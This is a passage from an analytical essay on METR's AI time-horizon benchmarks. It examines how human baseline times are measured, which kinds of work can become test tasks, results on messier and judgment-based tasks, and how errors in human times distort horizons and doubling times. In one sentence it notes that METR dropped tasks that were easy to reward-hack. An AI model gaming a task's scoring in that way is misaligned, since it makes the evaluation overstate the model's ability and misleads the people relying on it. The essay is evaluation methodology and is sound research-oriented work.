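Nobody appears to have published a larger comparison of insiders and outsiders on the same work since. METR has continued to work with maintainers, but on other questions. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted issues that the maintainers of open-source projects had already resolved. METR set up the software for each issue in advance, so the agents, like the maintainers, could start work immediately. This removed part of the time a newcomer needs to get started, but it didn't give the agents the maintainers' knowledge of the project, and METR was concerned that an issue's text might not contain enough context to solve it.

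Maintainer review is a noisy measure. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. The contractor's single score of 0.25 on issue 8 is therefore weak evidence about how much work was left.

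In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) still listed low versus high context first among the ways its benchmarks differ from the real world.

Rerunning the original issues with current models would not settle whether contractor or maintainer time better predicts the models' success. For a model with a horizon of 40 hours and the same slope of 0.6, the curve gives a success rate of over 99% on a 5-minute task and 94% on a 93-minute one. A few dozen runs would hardly be enough to distinguish those rates. The comparison now needs issues that take a maintainer days, with contractors timed on them as well, but the longest issue for which anyone recorded both times took a maintainer 20 minutes.

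## Which long jobs can be turned into test tasks

METR could time contractors on its own software issues because each issue was already written down and a maintainer was available to judge the result. Most work isn't set up this way, but a job can become a test task only if a stranger can do it from written instructions and a program or a grader can check the outcome. If AI models do better on such jobs than on other work of the same length, their time horizons overstate what they can do in an ordinary workplace.

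### What a working week loses on the way in

Take an invented software engineer who spends a 40-hour week on one new feature.

| Work | Hours | Could it be a test task? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out from colleagues what customers need | 6 | No, it depends on other people |
| Reviewing a colleague's related changes | 5 | No, it depends on knowing the project |
| Deciding what the feature should do | 5 | No, it has no clear goal |
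| Reorganizing old code to make it easier to maintain | 8 | No, a program can't check it |
| Watching the release for three days and fixing what breaks | 8 | No, it is too expensive to time |
| Writing a data converter to a fixed format | 8 | Yes |

The first two rows fail because a test task has to be self-contained. A task author could write the colleagues' views into the instructions, but somebody would have to collect those views first, and anything the author puts in the instructions is work the model no longer has to do.

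A test task also needs a clear goal. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to reward-hack (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). These changes were sensible, because a failure on a confusing task might be the task writer's fault. In a workplace, though, confusing requests are normal and sorting them out is part of the job. Models also have difficulty with this. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks.

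Reorganizing code is unsuitable as a test task because METR relies on software to check results, and reorganized code can pass every test and still be harder to maintain than before. A converter is suitable because software can check whether its output matches the expected file. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay in *Transformer*, quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. In follow-up work, METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm.

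Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Witkin reports that the people timed on HCAST tasks earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and estimates that each task had about three successful attempts. About half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so three successes take about six attempts. Six attempts cost $300 to $600 in hourly pay for a one-hour task and $12,000 to $24,000 for a 40-hour task, or more if people fail long tasks more often.

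Cost also affects which kinds of tasks METR includes. Very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would need more attempts to get a successful baseline. The test environments usually change only when the agent acts on them, so a task like watching a live release would not fit even if METR could afford to time it.

Only the data converter is left, an 8-hour task from a job that takes the engineer a 40-hour week. The proportions are invented, but a suite built this way will tend to leave out long jobs and include only short pieces of them.

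### Long tasks that can't be split

Short tasks joined together until they add up to a week don't count as a week-long task under METR's definition, which requires a coherent unit of work that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces". That excludes the thousand maths problems and a search through ten million words of text for a few hidden facts, because many people could each take a share. Without this rule, a model with a one-hour horizon could get a horizon of any length if someone gave it enough separate problems.

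The definition makes long tasks hard to find. A job's steps have to depend on each other, but none can depend on anything outside the instructions and files. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. In METR's example of debugging a complex system, later fixes depend on earlier ones. In a real project, other people will have made many of the earlier fixes, some of them years ago. The job is hard to hand over because someone who takes over halfway through needs to know that history.

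Some long jobs meet both requirements. METR's 8-hour task of making a trading program run thirty times as fast is complicated, but all it exchanges with the outside world is one program and one number. Rewriting an existing program so that it behaves exactly the same and proving a theorem are similar. But these jobs are a particular kind of long work, unlike the engineer's week, which was long because it involved customers, colleagues and old code.

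Epoch AI argues, using email as an example, that real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate. Some of the context an AI assistant lacks is easy to supply, for example by giving it access to a calendar. But automating email completely might require people to record their in-person conversations, which raises privacy and security problems. Epoch AI says this kind of dependence on context is one reason automation has historically required companies to reorganize their work.

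### The argument from fuzzy tasks

A task is fuzzy if its goal is unclear or its result is hard to check. Choosing a research direction is fuzzy in both ways. Long jobs probably contain more fuzzy work than short ones, because there is more time for the goal to change and more decisions that nobody can check until later. If so, a test suite represents long jobs less well than short ones. If models are also worse at fuzzy work, a time horizon overstates their ability on real work, especially on long jobs.

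Suppose 80% of one-hour jobs can be turned into test tasks, but only 20% of 40-hour jobs can. Suppose also that any model succeeds 50% of the time on test tasks whose length equals its time horizon, and 10% of the time on jobs of that length that can't be turned into test tasks.

- A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 42% of all one-hour jobs (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%).
- A later model with a 40-hour horizon would complete only 18% of all 40-hour jobs (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%).

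In this example, the 40-fold rise in the horizon is accurate for test tasks, but the second model is much further than the first from doing half of all jobs as long as its horizon.

The argument depends on the claims that long jobs are fuzzier and that models are better at tasks with a clear check. The first claim rests mostly on people's experience of software work. The second has more support. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up where correctness is harder to check.

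Some tasks also let a model measure its progress as it works, for example by timing a program after each change. People call such tasks hill-climbable, because the model can keep the changes that improve its result. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* suggests that hill-climbable tasks are common in training data and are also inherently easier for models. This is the author's guess based on METR's results and records of the models' attempts, but it fits what Kwa and colleagues noticed when they read failed attempts, which was that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback and where they had to search for relevant information.

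In *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, Adam Scholl (2025) calls a problem "benchmarkable" if someone can specify it precisely and check solutions automatically, which requires already knowing what would count as a solution. For many important problems, working that out is a large part of the difficulty, so Scholl expects benchmarkable problems to be easier on the whole, though some famous open problems in mathematics are exceptions. Companies can also train models on any criteria they can write down. Scholl concludes that the bias affects nearly all AI benchmarks.

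Scholl doubts that human time measures difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call the voyage three fifths as hard as the discovery. One commenter replied that the trend doesn't need a theory of difficulty, any more than the scaling laws that relate a model's size to its performance do. That is a reasonable defense of forecasting more test tasks, but it doesn't help much with jobs that nobody has been able to test.

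Long tasks test some fuzzy skills indirectly. An agent with a clear but ambitious goal still has to decide what to try first, when to give up on an approach and how to divide its time. The final score depends on those decisions, even though nobody grades them. A week-long task with an automatic score is therefore a better test of judgment than a five-minute one, though it still doesn't test whether the agent can choose a worthwhile goal.

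The gap between test tasks and real work may be large. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to calculate that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam estimated the longer horizons from the models' scores on another index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. Company work also needs more context than METR's tasks, and the ratios don't separate the effect of context from that of fuzziness.

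### Did messier tasks show slower progress?

Kwa and colleagues anticipated the objection that their tasks were too tidy. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every "messiness" factor that applied, out of 16, such as whether the task was novel, limited the agent's resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But models improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

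If that pattern holds for real work, time horizons will grow at the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones, but models will reach any given length later on messy tasks. Suppose the horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of the horizon on tidy ones. The lag is then two doublings, which is 14 months at the seven-month doubling time in the original paper and about seven months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

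Witkin draws a different conclusion from the same analysis. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are more like real work. The models in that graph date from 2025 at the latest, so the 30% figure is no longer a guide to what AI can do. It is also a raw average over tasks of many lengths, so it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to messiness. But Witkin is right that the messier half matters more to readers who want to know about real jobs.

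Results on these tasks may not answer the objection, since all of the tasks had already met the conditions for entering the suite. Their average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The messier half was therefore messy only compared with the rest of the suite. For this reason, one commenter on Scholl's essay called the result very weak evidence about benchmark bias.

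One of the 16 factors, which Epoch AI lists as "Not purely automatic scoring", should have been zero for every task because Kwa and colleagues scored them all automatically. The analysis therefore could not test the difference that matters most to the fuzzy-task argument.

The result is still some evidence that a little mess doesn't stop models from improving. If it did, the messier half would probably have shown it. But applying the result to a job that scores 12 requires assuming that the trend stays the same well beyond the tested range.

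### Testing judgment directly

In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR included tasks that call for judgment and that software can't score. Newsroom America summarized the results from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

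METR designs evaluations as part of its own work, so its staff can recognize a good design. But every attempt takes up staff time, because a researcher has to read the design and think about whether it would work, rather than leaving the scoring to a program that can handle a thousand runs overnight.

The philosophical task was probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which METR (2026) had used two months earlier as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, created LMCA. It covers topics such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety, where experts disagree about the right answer but can recognize a bad argument. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. The model rates the critique, and its rating counts as good if it agrees with the experts' rating.

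The experts rate each critique on several separate qualities and also give it an overall rating. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) defines "centrality" as how important the point under attack is to the position, and "strength" as how successful the attack is. A critique that refutes a minor example but leaves the main claim untouched would rate high on strength and low on centrality.

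The version described by Epoch AI has 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that rates critiques at random would score about zero. A model that rates every critique ten points too high could still score 100, because correlation depends only on whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The creators estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85, since experts don't fully agree with each other. They based this estimate on around 50 critiques that four to six people rated independently.

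LMCA doesn't need fresh grading for each new model because it reuses the experts' ratings. But it does this by limiting each judgment to a critique that someone can read and rate in one sitting, so it covers fuzzy work but not long work. Its score is also a correlation, which doesn't convert naturally into working hours.

Models have been improving on judgment tasks too. METR placed Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". If none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful, an evaluation can clear the bar without being useful. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, so nobody can say whether judgment is improving as fast as coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

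A model can do very well on one kind of task and poorly on the other. Mythos 5 solved some of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. On a more open-ended research task in the same evaluation, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

### Work that people already pay for

Another way to get realistic tasks is to collect jobs that someone has already delegated or written up. The work is then known to be worth money, and the brief is more likely to be realistic.

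SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, uses software jobs from the freelance website Upwork. According to Kwa and colleagues, it has 1,400 tasks, with total payments of over $1 million. In some tasks the model writes code, and in others it chooses between freelancers' proposals as a manager would. Pay was a poor guide to what models could do, though it looks like a possible substitute for human time because longer and harder jobs should cost more. In the public half of the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26% of the coding tasks and 45% of the management tasks, or a little over a third overall, and earned 42% of the money. If it had failed mainly on the expensive jobs, it would have earned a much smaller share of the money than its share of tasks completed. Pay also depends on how urgent a job is and who is available to do it.

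GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, covers much more than software. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the expert's or better in 48% of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

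The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, came out within weeks of GDPval. It contains 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and game development, which took people an average of 29 hours. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, whereas AI was nearly level with experts on GDPval. These figures are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but they show how much results depend on the choice of work, even when both benchmarks use realistic professional tasks. The Remote Labor Index projects were longer and relied more on images, video and 3D models. The grading also differed, because GDPval's graders judged which of two results was better.

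All of these benchmarks still have the original selection problem. Freelance jobs are ones that a client thought worth describing to a stranger, and the Remote Labor Index also left out work that involved dealing with the client directly or working in a team. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks based them on their own jobs, which would normally have needed plenty of context, but they had to put everything the model needed into a written request and a set of files. A professional who writes such a request has already decided what needs doing, so the seven hours don't include that decision.

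Companies may also keep the work that needs the most local knowledge in-house, as the clients of America's early contract laboratories probably did. If so, even a large collection of freelance jobs will contain few of the long projects that only insiders can do.

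## What happens when contractors are paid to attempt long tasks

To measure how long a test task takes people, METR pays contractors to attempt it and times them. On many of its longer tasks, fewer than half of these attempts succeed, so the measured length of those tasks depends on a minority of attempts.

### From assignment to recorded time

METR tries to give each baseliner tasks in a field they know. According to Kwa and colleagues, it also records their screen and audio so reviewers can check for cheating. For HCAST tasks, the baseliner aims for a target score and submits an answer when they think they have reached it.

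On top of their hourly pay, baseliners got bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR paid for up to eight hours on any one task.

RE-Bench used the same pool of people under different rules. Everyone had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so there was no target to miss and no reward for finishing early. They could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised the human scores and therefore the pass mark for models.

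The 558 attempts on the two sets took up nearly all of METR's 2,529 hours of baselining, or about four and a half hours each. At the $50 to $100 an hour that Witkin reports, the 2,529 hours would cost between $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses.

On HCAST alone, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes, a rate of 62%. The other 170 or so were mostly failures, but they also include attempts that METR threw out for problems such as using forbidden AI tools. (The lower rate of 286 in 558 apparently comes from adding the RE-Bench runs to the total.)

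### Why people stop before they finish

Some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for no clear reason, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that they got bored or were interrupted. Reviewers also saw people abandon tasks that seemed well within their abilities.

The pay scheme encouraged this. Suppose, with invented figures, that success earns a $400 bonus on an eight-hour task and a $100 bonus on a two-hour task. After half an hour on the long task, a baseliner thinks they have a 20% chance of finishing it, so staying is worth $80 in expected bonuses. If they have a 70% chance on each two-hour task, a day spent on four of them is worth $280. The hourly pay is the same either way, so the baseliner does better to submit a quick guess, in case it is right, and move on. Kwa and colleagues say that their contractors faced this kind of choice.

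The problem is worst for long tasks. After half an hour, a contractor can tell little about whether an eight-hour job will work out, and can lose a whole day by wrongly deciding to stay.

For contractors who do stay, the few minutes that instructions and submission add to a short task hardly matter over eight hours. But baseliners in METR's 50 recordings spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, and that time probably grows with the task. A quarter of an eight-hour task is two hours, which someone who used the same tools every day might not need.

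### How the success filter shortens a task

METR drops failed attempts before it calculates a task's length. In a hypothetical example, six contractors would each need between 3 and 20 hours to finish a task.

| Contractor | Hours needed | What happens | Time that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Finishes | 3 hours |
| B | 5 | Finishes | 5 hours |
| C | 7 | Finishes | 7 hours |
| D | 10 | Runs out of time at 8 hours | None |
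| E | 14 | Runs out of time at 8 hours | None |
| F | 20 | Gives up after 1 hour | None |

The geometric mean of all six times is 8.2 hours, but METR would see only the first three and rate the task at 4.7 hours. If contractor C had also left early for better-paid work, the rating would fall to 3.9 hours, although the task would be just as hard.

Treating failed attempts as if they were finished when the contractor stopped would make the rating even less accurate. Contractor F stopped after an hour, so F's time would be averaged in as a one-hour completion, and the rating would be 4.3.

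Dropping failed attempts doesn't bias the measured times if failure is unrelated to speed. If a power cut had ended half the attempts at random, for example, the remaining times would still be a fair sample. But the time limit and the pay scheme both tend to remove slow people, so they do bias the sample.

Kwa and colleagues filtered anyway, partly because working out how the chance of success rises with time spent would take far more attempts at each task than they could collect. They also wanted to exclude failures caused by things that don't apply to models, such as boredom.

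Some causes do apply to models, though. Imagine a task where an hour's work narrows the answer down to four equally likely options. One contractor in four guesses correctly, and METR records a one-hour task. A model that does the same work equally well also fails three times out of four, so it looks bad at one-hour tasks even though it is as good as the contractors whose times METR used. Kwa and colleagues accept that counting only successful attempts probably makes their longer tasks look too short and models look less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

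### A human time horizon of an hour and a half

METR also scored its contractors as if they were a model, by fitting the same success curve to their successes and failures. Their time horizon was about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight, since they were paid for up to eight hours. In the same paper, o3 had a longer horizon of 110 minutes.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that uses METR's fitted human curve, puts the figure at 98 minutes and the slope at 0.38. That is a gentle slope, which means that the contractors' success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. Putting both numbers into METR's formula gives these rates:

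| Task length | Contractors' fitted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% |
| 1 hour | 57% |
| 4 hours | 38% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 16 hours | 22% |
| 40 hours | 15% |

The last row is an extrapolation well beyond most of the data.

Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5-hour figure is artificially low because many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme. A contractor who leaves after 20 minutes because another task pays better reveals very little about what they could do in eight hours.

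The essay's author accepts that the human data are weak but argues for using them anyway. The usual time horizon requires a model to succeed half the time at every length, and nobody has shown that people can do that. On METR's human curve, contractors would complete about 3% of month-long tasks, so it seems odd to withhold the label "human-level" from a model until it completes 50%. (The 3% fits a calendar month of about 730 hours. For a working month of 167 hours, the curve gives 7%.)

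The essay instead looks for the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the contractors' curve, below which the model is more reliable. GPT-5 had an ordinary horizon of 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the contractors on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. At that length, both succeeded about 36% of the time. Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary measure over the same period.

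METR then published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's slope was 0.40, almost the same as the contractors' 0.38, so the two curves were nearly parallel and crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warned against taking this number seriously and tried a hypothetical group of better-motivated contractors, who would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The crossing point for this group was 36 minutes.

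The measure can drop from 800,000 years to 36 minutes when the human success rate roughly doubles, so it can't be used until someone measures that rate properly. The essay's author also concludes that METR needs better baselines. A commenter raised a more basic problem by asking what a 50% success rate on a year-long task would mean for a person. Would the half who failed never manage it, even in ten years? Many of METR's contractors might only have needed a second day.

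The essay does establish the narrower claim that Opus 4.5 was more reliable than METR's contractors at every length in METR's task suite, under METR's pay scheme. That matters to someone choosing between the two on those terms, who is left without a result whether the contractor lacks the ability or gets bored and leaves. It matters much less for judging how hard a task is, because that depends on why the contractor failed. METR has recordings that might show how many contractors lacked the ability and how many gave up, but Kwa and colleagues don't separate the two. They say only that a "substantial fraction" of the failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to models, and they count both missing expertise and giving up among those causes.

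### Few long tasks have a measured time

When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The measured share dropped from 43% to 16%, just as the leading models were reaching tasks of that length.

Even the count of six may be too high. Half of the original 14 tasks came from RE-Bench, where eight hours is a time limit METR set in advance. If METR counted any of these as measured, it included tasks that people attempted but that nobody timed to completion.

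An eight-hour limit also prevents measurement of longer times. Someone who would need nine hours counts as a failure, so the average successful time can't exceed eight hours. The longest HCAST task is rated at 30 hours, a figure that must have come from an estimate or an attempt outside the usual limit.

METR also collects too few attempts at each long task to be sure that one will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number at about four per task. If each attempt at an eight-hour task has a 30% chance of success, all four would fail on about a quarter of those tasks. If each attempt at a 40-hour task has a 15% chance, all four would fail on just over half. Even when one person succeeds, the estimate of the task's length depends on how long that person took on one occasion.

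For tasks without a usable baseline, METR relies on expert estimates or on times from quality-assurance tests, in which someone does the task to check that it works. These testers didn't follow the strict baseline conditions, and many were METR staff. Researchers also look at how long people took on similar tasks, but this is harder for the longest tasks because few of them have recorded times.

More money would help. Three people working for 40 hours each would cost $6,000 at $50 an hour and $18,000 at $150, the two rates METR has paid software developers in its productivity studies. Kwa and colleagues assumed $143.61 an hour for an expert, based on a Google engineer's salary, which would bring the total to about $17,200.

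Those sums cover three attempts. If only 15% succeed, METR would need about 20 attempts to get three successes. That would cost between $40,000 and $120,000 per task if everyone used all their hours, or between $2 million and $6 million for fifty such tasks. The real cost would be lower because people who give up early cost less. Paying more for persistence might raise the success rate and lower the total, although each attempt would then cost more.

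These are large sums for a nonprofit, but not for the AI industry. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski argued that harder benchmarks cost more to build but are also worth more, because what stronger models can do matters more.

Spending more money doesn't shorten the calendar time, however. A 167-hour task takes a contractor a full month. If the first group all fail, a second group takes another month, and by then more than half of a 3.6-month doubling time has passed. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models could do almost everything in METR's enlarged suite within weeks of its release.

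### Week-long tasks that nobody has timed

Adamczewski also co-created Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR that contains much longer tasks. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, which it can run any number of times. Its version has to produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests it has never seen.

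One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best AI versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests.

Epoch AI believes that gotree would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI, and that the hardest programs would take months. Adamczewski said on the podcast that such times "are guesses. We don't have data on this." He called his own estimate of several weeks for another 16,000-line program extremely speculative.

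At 40 hours a week, the gotree range is 80 to 680 hours. Paying three people $50 an hour to measure how long the task takes would cost between $12,000 and $102,000, even if all of them succeeded. The AI's attempt cost less than one person's pay for a day at that rate.

MirrorCode is close to an ideal job to give a stranger, because the documentation and the working program contain everything the contractor needs, and a computer can check the result. Lack of context therefore doesn't explain the missing times. The bigger obstacles are probably the length and cost of a 17-week job and the difficulty of finding anyone who wants to do it by hand.

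### Finding people who will work without AI

METR ran into this difficulty in a study of how much AI speeds up software developers. From August 2025, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. The study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. But in an update the following February, METR (2026) called its results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI.

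Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another didn't complete any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. A third said that working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

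The missing tasks are therefore the ones where AI saves the most time. Among developers who also took part in METR's earlier study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving is probably larger.

METR had also cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, which it says probably discouraged some people, although it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It says the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

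These developers were insiders working on their own projects, and they wanted the work finished. A baseliner has no stake in the result and has agreed to work under METR's rules, so a ban on AI should bother them less. But they could still spend the same week earning money with AI. A freelancer who charges $1,000 for a job that takes 20 hours by hand earns $50 an hour. If AI cuts the job to 2 hours and clients keep paying the same price, the freelancer earns $500 an hour, and METR's old rate of $150 no longer looks generous. Competition would presumably push the price of such jobs down, but the best users of AI would still be the least likely to accept an offer to work without it.

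Giving up AI for a 30-minute task is a small inconvenience for a contractor, but giving it up for a month could mean turning down several projects. A ban is also harder to enforce over a month, because reviewers would have 167 hours of recordings to check for each attempt, compared with eight hours for an eight-hour task.

METR suggested that shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay would make people more willing to follow the rules. Higher pay could also help with long baselines, but shortening the experiments can't. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, people had eight hours to speed up a script that further trains an AI model, a job that closely resembles one of the RE-Bench tasks. METR assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and nobody worked without AI.

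## How errors in human time change the horizon and its growth rate

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact, so any error in the times carries through to the horizons. If all the times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but horizons still double at the same rate. If that factor grows or shrinks as tasks get longer, the measured growth rate is also wrong, and can be too high or too low.

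### The same error on every task

METR's formula for a model's success rate, σ(β(log h − log t)), depends only on the gap between the logarithms of the horizon h and the task length t. If the recorded time for every task is k times too long, every log t is too high by log k, so the fitted log h rises by the same amount and the slope β stays the same. For example, if METR had recorded twice the true time for every task, a model with a 4-hour horizon would appear to have an 8-hour one.

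On METR's chart, this error moves every point up by the same distance, so the trend line's slope and the doubling time stay the same. The date when the line reaches a given task length moves by log₂ k doubling times.

| Error in every time (k) | Doublings | Shift in dates, doubling every 3.6 months | Shift in dates, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 0.3 | 1.2 months | 2.3 months |
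| 5-fold | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 18-fold | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |

The 5-fold and 18-fold rows use the gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own software issues. They are extreme cases, because METR's test tasks need much less context than those issues. The 1.25-fold row comes from a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, in which METR's Thomas Kwa says that taking the ordinary average of people's times, instead of the geometric mean, would make them about 25% longer.

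If contractors always take five times as long as insiders, a forecast based on contractor times of when AI will do a month of an insider's work is about eight months too early at the recent growth rate. The same fivefold difference would shift the forecast by fewer months if horizons grew faster.

### Random errors in single tasks

People differ a lot in how long they take on the same task. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) estimates that 80% of single baselines fall within about threefold of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within fourfold. Averaging successful attempts reduces the error. Under METR's noise model, the average of two would be within twofold of the true length about 80% of the time, and the average of four within about 1.6-fold.

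If these errors are unrelated to anything else, they mostly cancel out, because a model's horizon depends on many tasks and some times are too long while others are too short. Kwa and colleagues checked this by multiplying every task's length by a random factor, drawn from the spread they had seen in baseline times, and recalculating the date of a one-month horizon. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the extra noise made little difference.

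Random errors in human time make success seem to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, because some tasks labeled as short are really long and models fail them. This lowers the 80% horizon.

Errors in human time can also inflate the 50% horizon of the best models. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite all take 8 hours, but some are recorded as 4 hours and others as 16. A model that completes 60% of them will seem to complete 60% of 16-hour tasks, although the suite doesn't contain any. In the middle of the range, longer tasks with underestimated times would roughly balance shorter tasks with overestimated times, but at the top there are no longer tasks to balance the overestimates.

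To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how far horizons moved, and extrapolated backwards to what they would have been with no noise. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%, because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. As a simpler check, METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%. Noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

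An error confined to the newest models tilts the trend, and the tilt is larger over a shorter period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, which is one doubling every 4.6 months. With the lower figure for Opus 4.6, it becomes one every 5 months. But from o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of 2 hours on the same suite, the doubling time goes from 3.9 months to 5.2. So noise could account for a good part of the recent acceleration while hardly affecting the three-year trend. (Both calculations use only the first and last models, so they are rougher than a fitted line.)

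### Errors that change with length

The ratio of contractor time to insider time may also depend on the length of the job. A simple way to write this is

contractor time = a × (insider time)^g

where a and g are constants. If g is 1, contractors take a times as long on every job, as in the case of a constant error. If g is below 1, their disadvantage shrinks as jobs get longer, and if g is above 1, it grows.

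Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂(contractor time) = log₂ a + g × log₂(insider time)

One doubling of insider time is therefore g doublings of contractor time. Horizons convert in the same way, so a model whose horizon doubles in contractor time has gained 1/g doublings in insider time. Therefore

doubling time in insider terms = g × doubling time in contractor terms

The constant a has dropped out. It affects how long the horizons are but not how fast they grow.

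METR found that horizons on its January 2026 suite had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The table below converts this doubling time under two opposite assumptions about how the ratio of a newcomer's time to a maintainer's changes as tasks get longer. In the first, the ratio shrinks, following the line fitted to METR's internal issues, where a newcomer needs about 70 minutes to get started and then a little over twice the maintainer's time. In the second, which is hypothetical, the ratio grows. A contractor takes as long as a maintainer on a 10-minute job but four times as long on a 16-hour job, because they have to learn how the project's many parts affect each other.

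| | Shrinking gap | Growing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Short job, insider | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Short job, contractor | 81 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Long job, insider | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Long job, contractor | 18 hours | 64 hours |
| g | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| Doubling time in insider terms | 75 days | 171 days |
| Growth per year in insider terms | 29-fold | 4.4-fold |

Contractor times can make progress look too slow or too fast, depending on how the need for context grows with task length. If getting context adds mostly the same amount of time to every task, horizons measured in insiders' times have grown faster than METR's chart suggests. If long tasks need disproportionately more context, those horizons have grown more slowly. Both results lie outside METR's confidence interval, which accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs but not for systematic error in the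 human times.

With a fixed cost, however, g varies with length, and the 0.57 is an average over a range in which it changes a great deal. On the same fitted line, g at any one length is the share of the contractor's time that isn't the fixed 70 minutes.

| Insider time | Contractor time | g at that length | Doubling time in insider terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.13 | 17 days |
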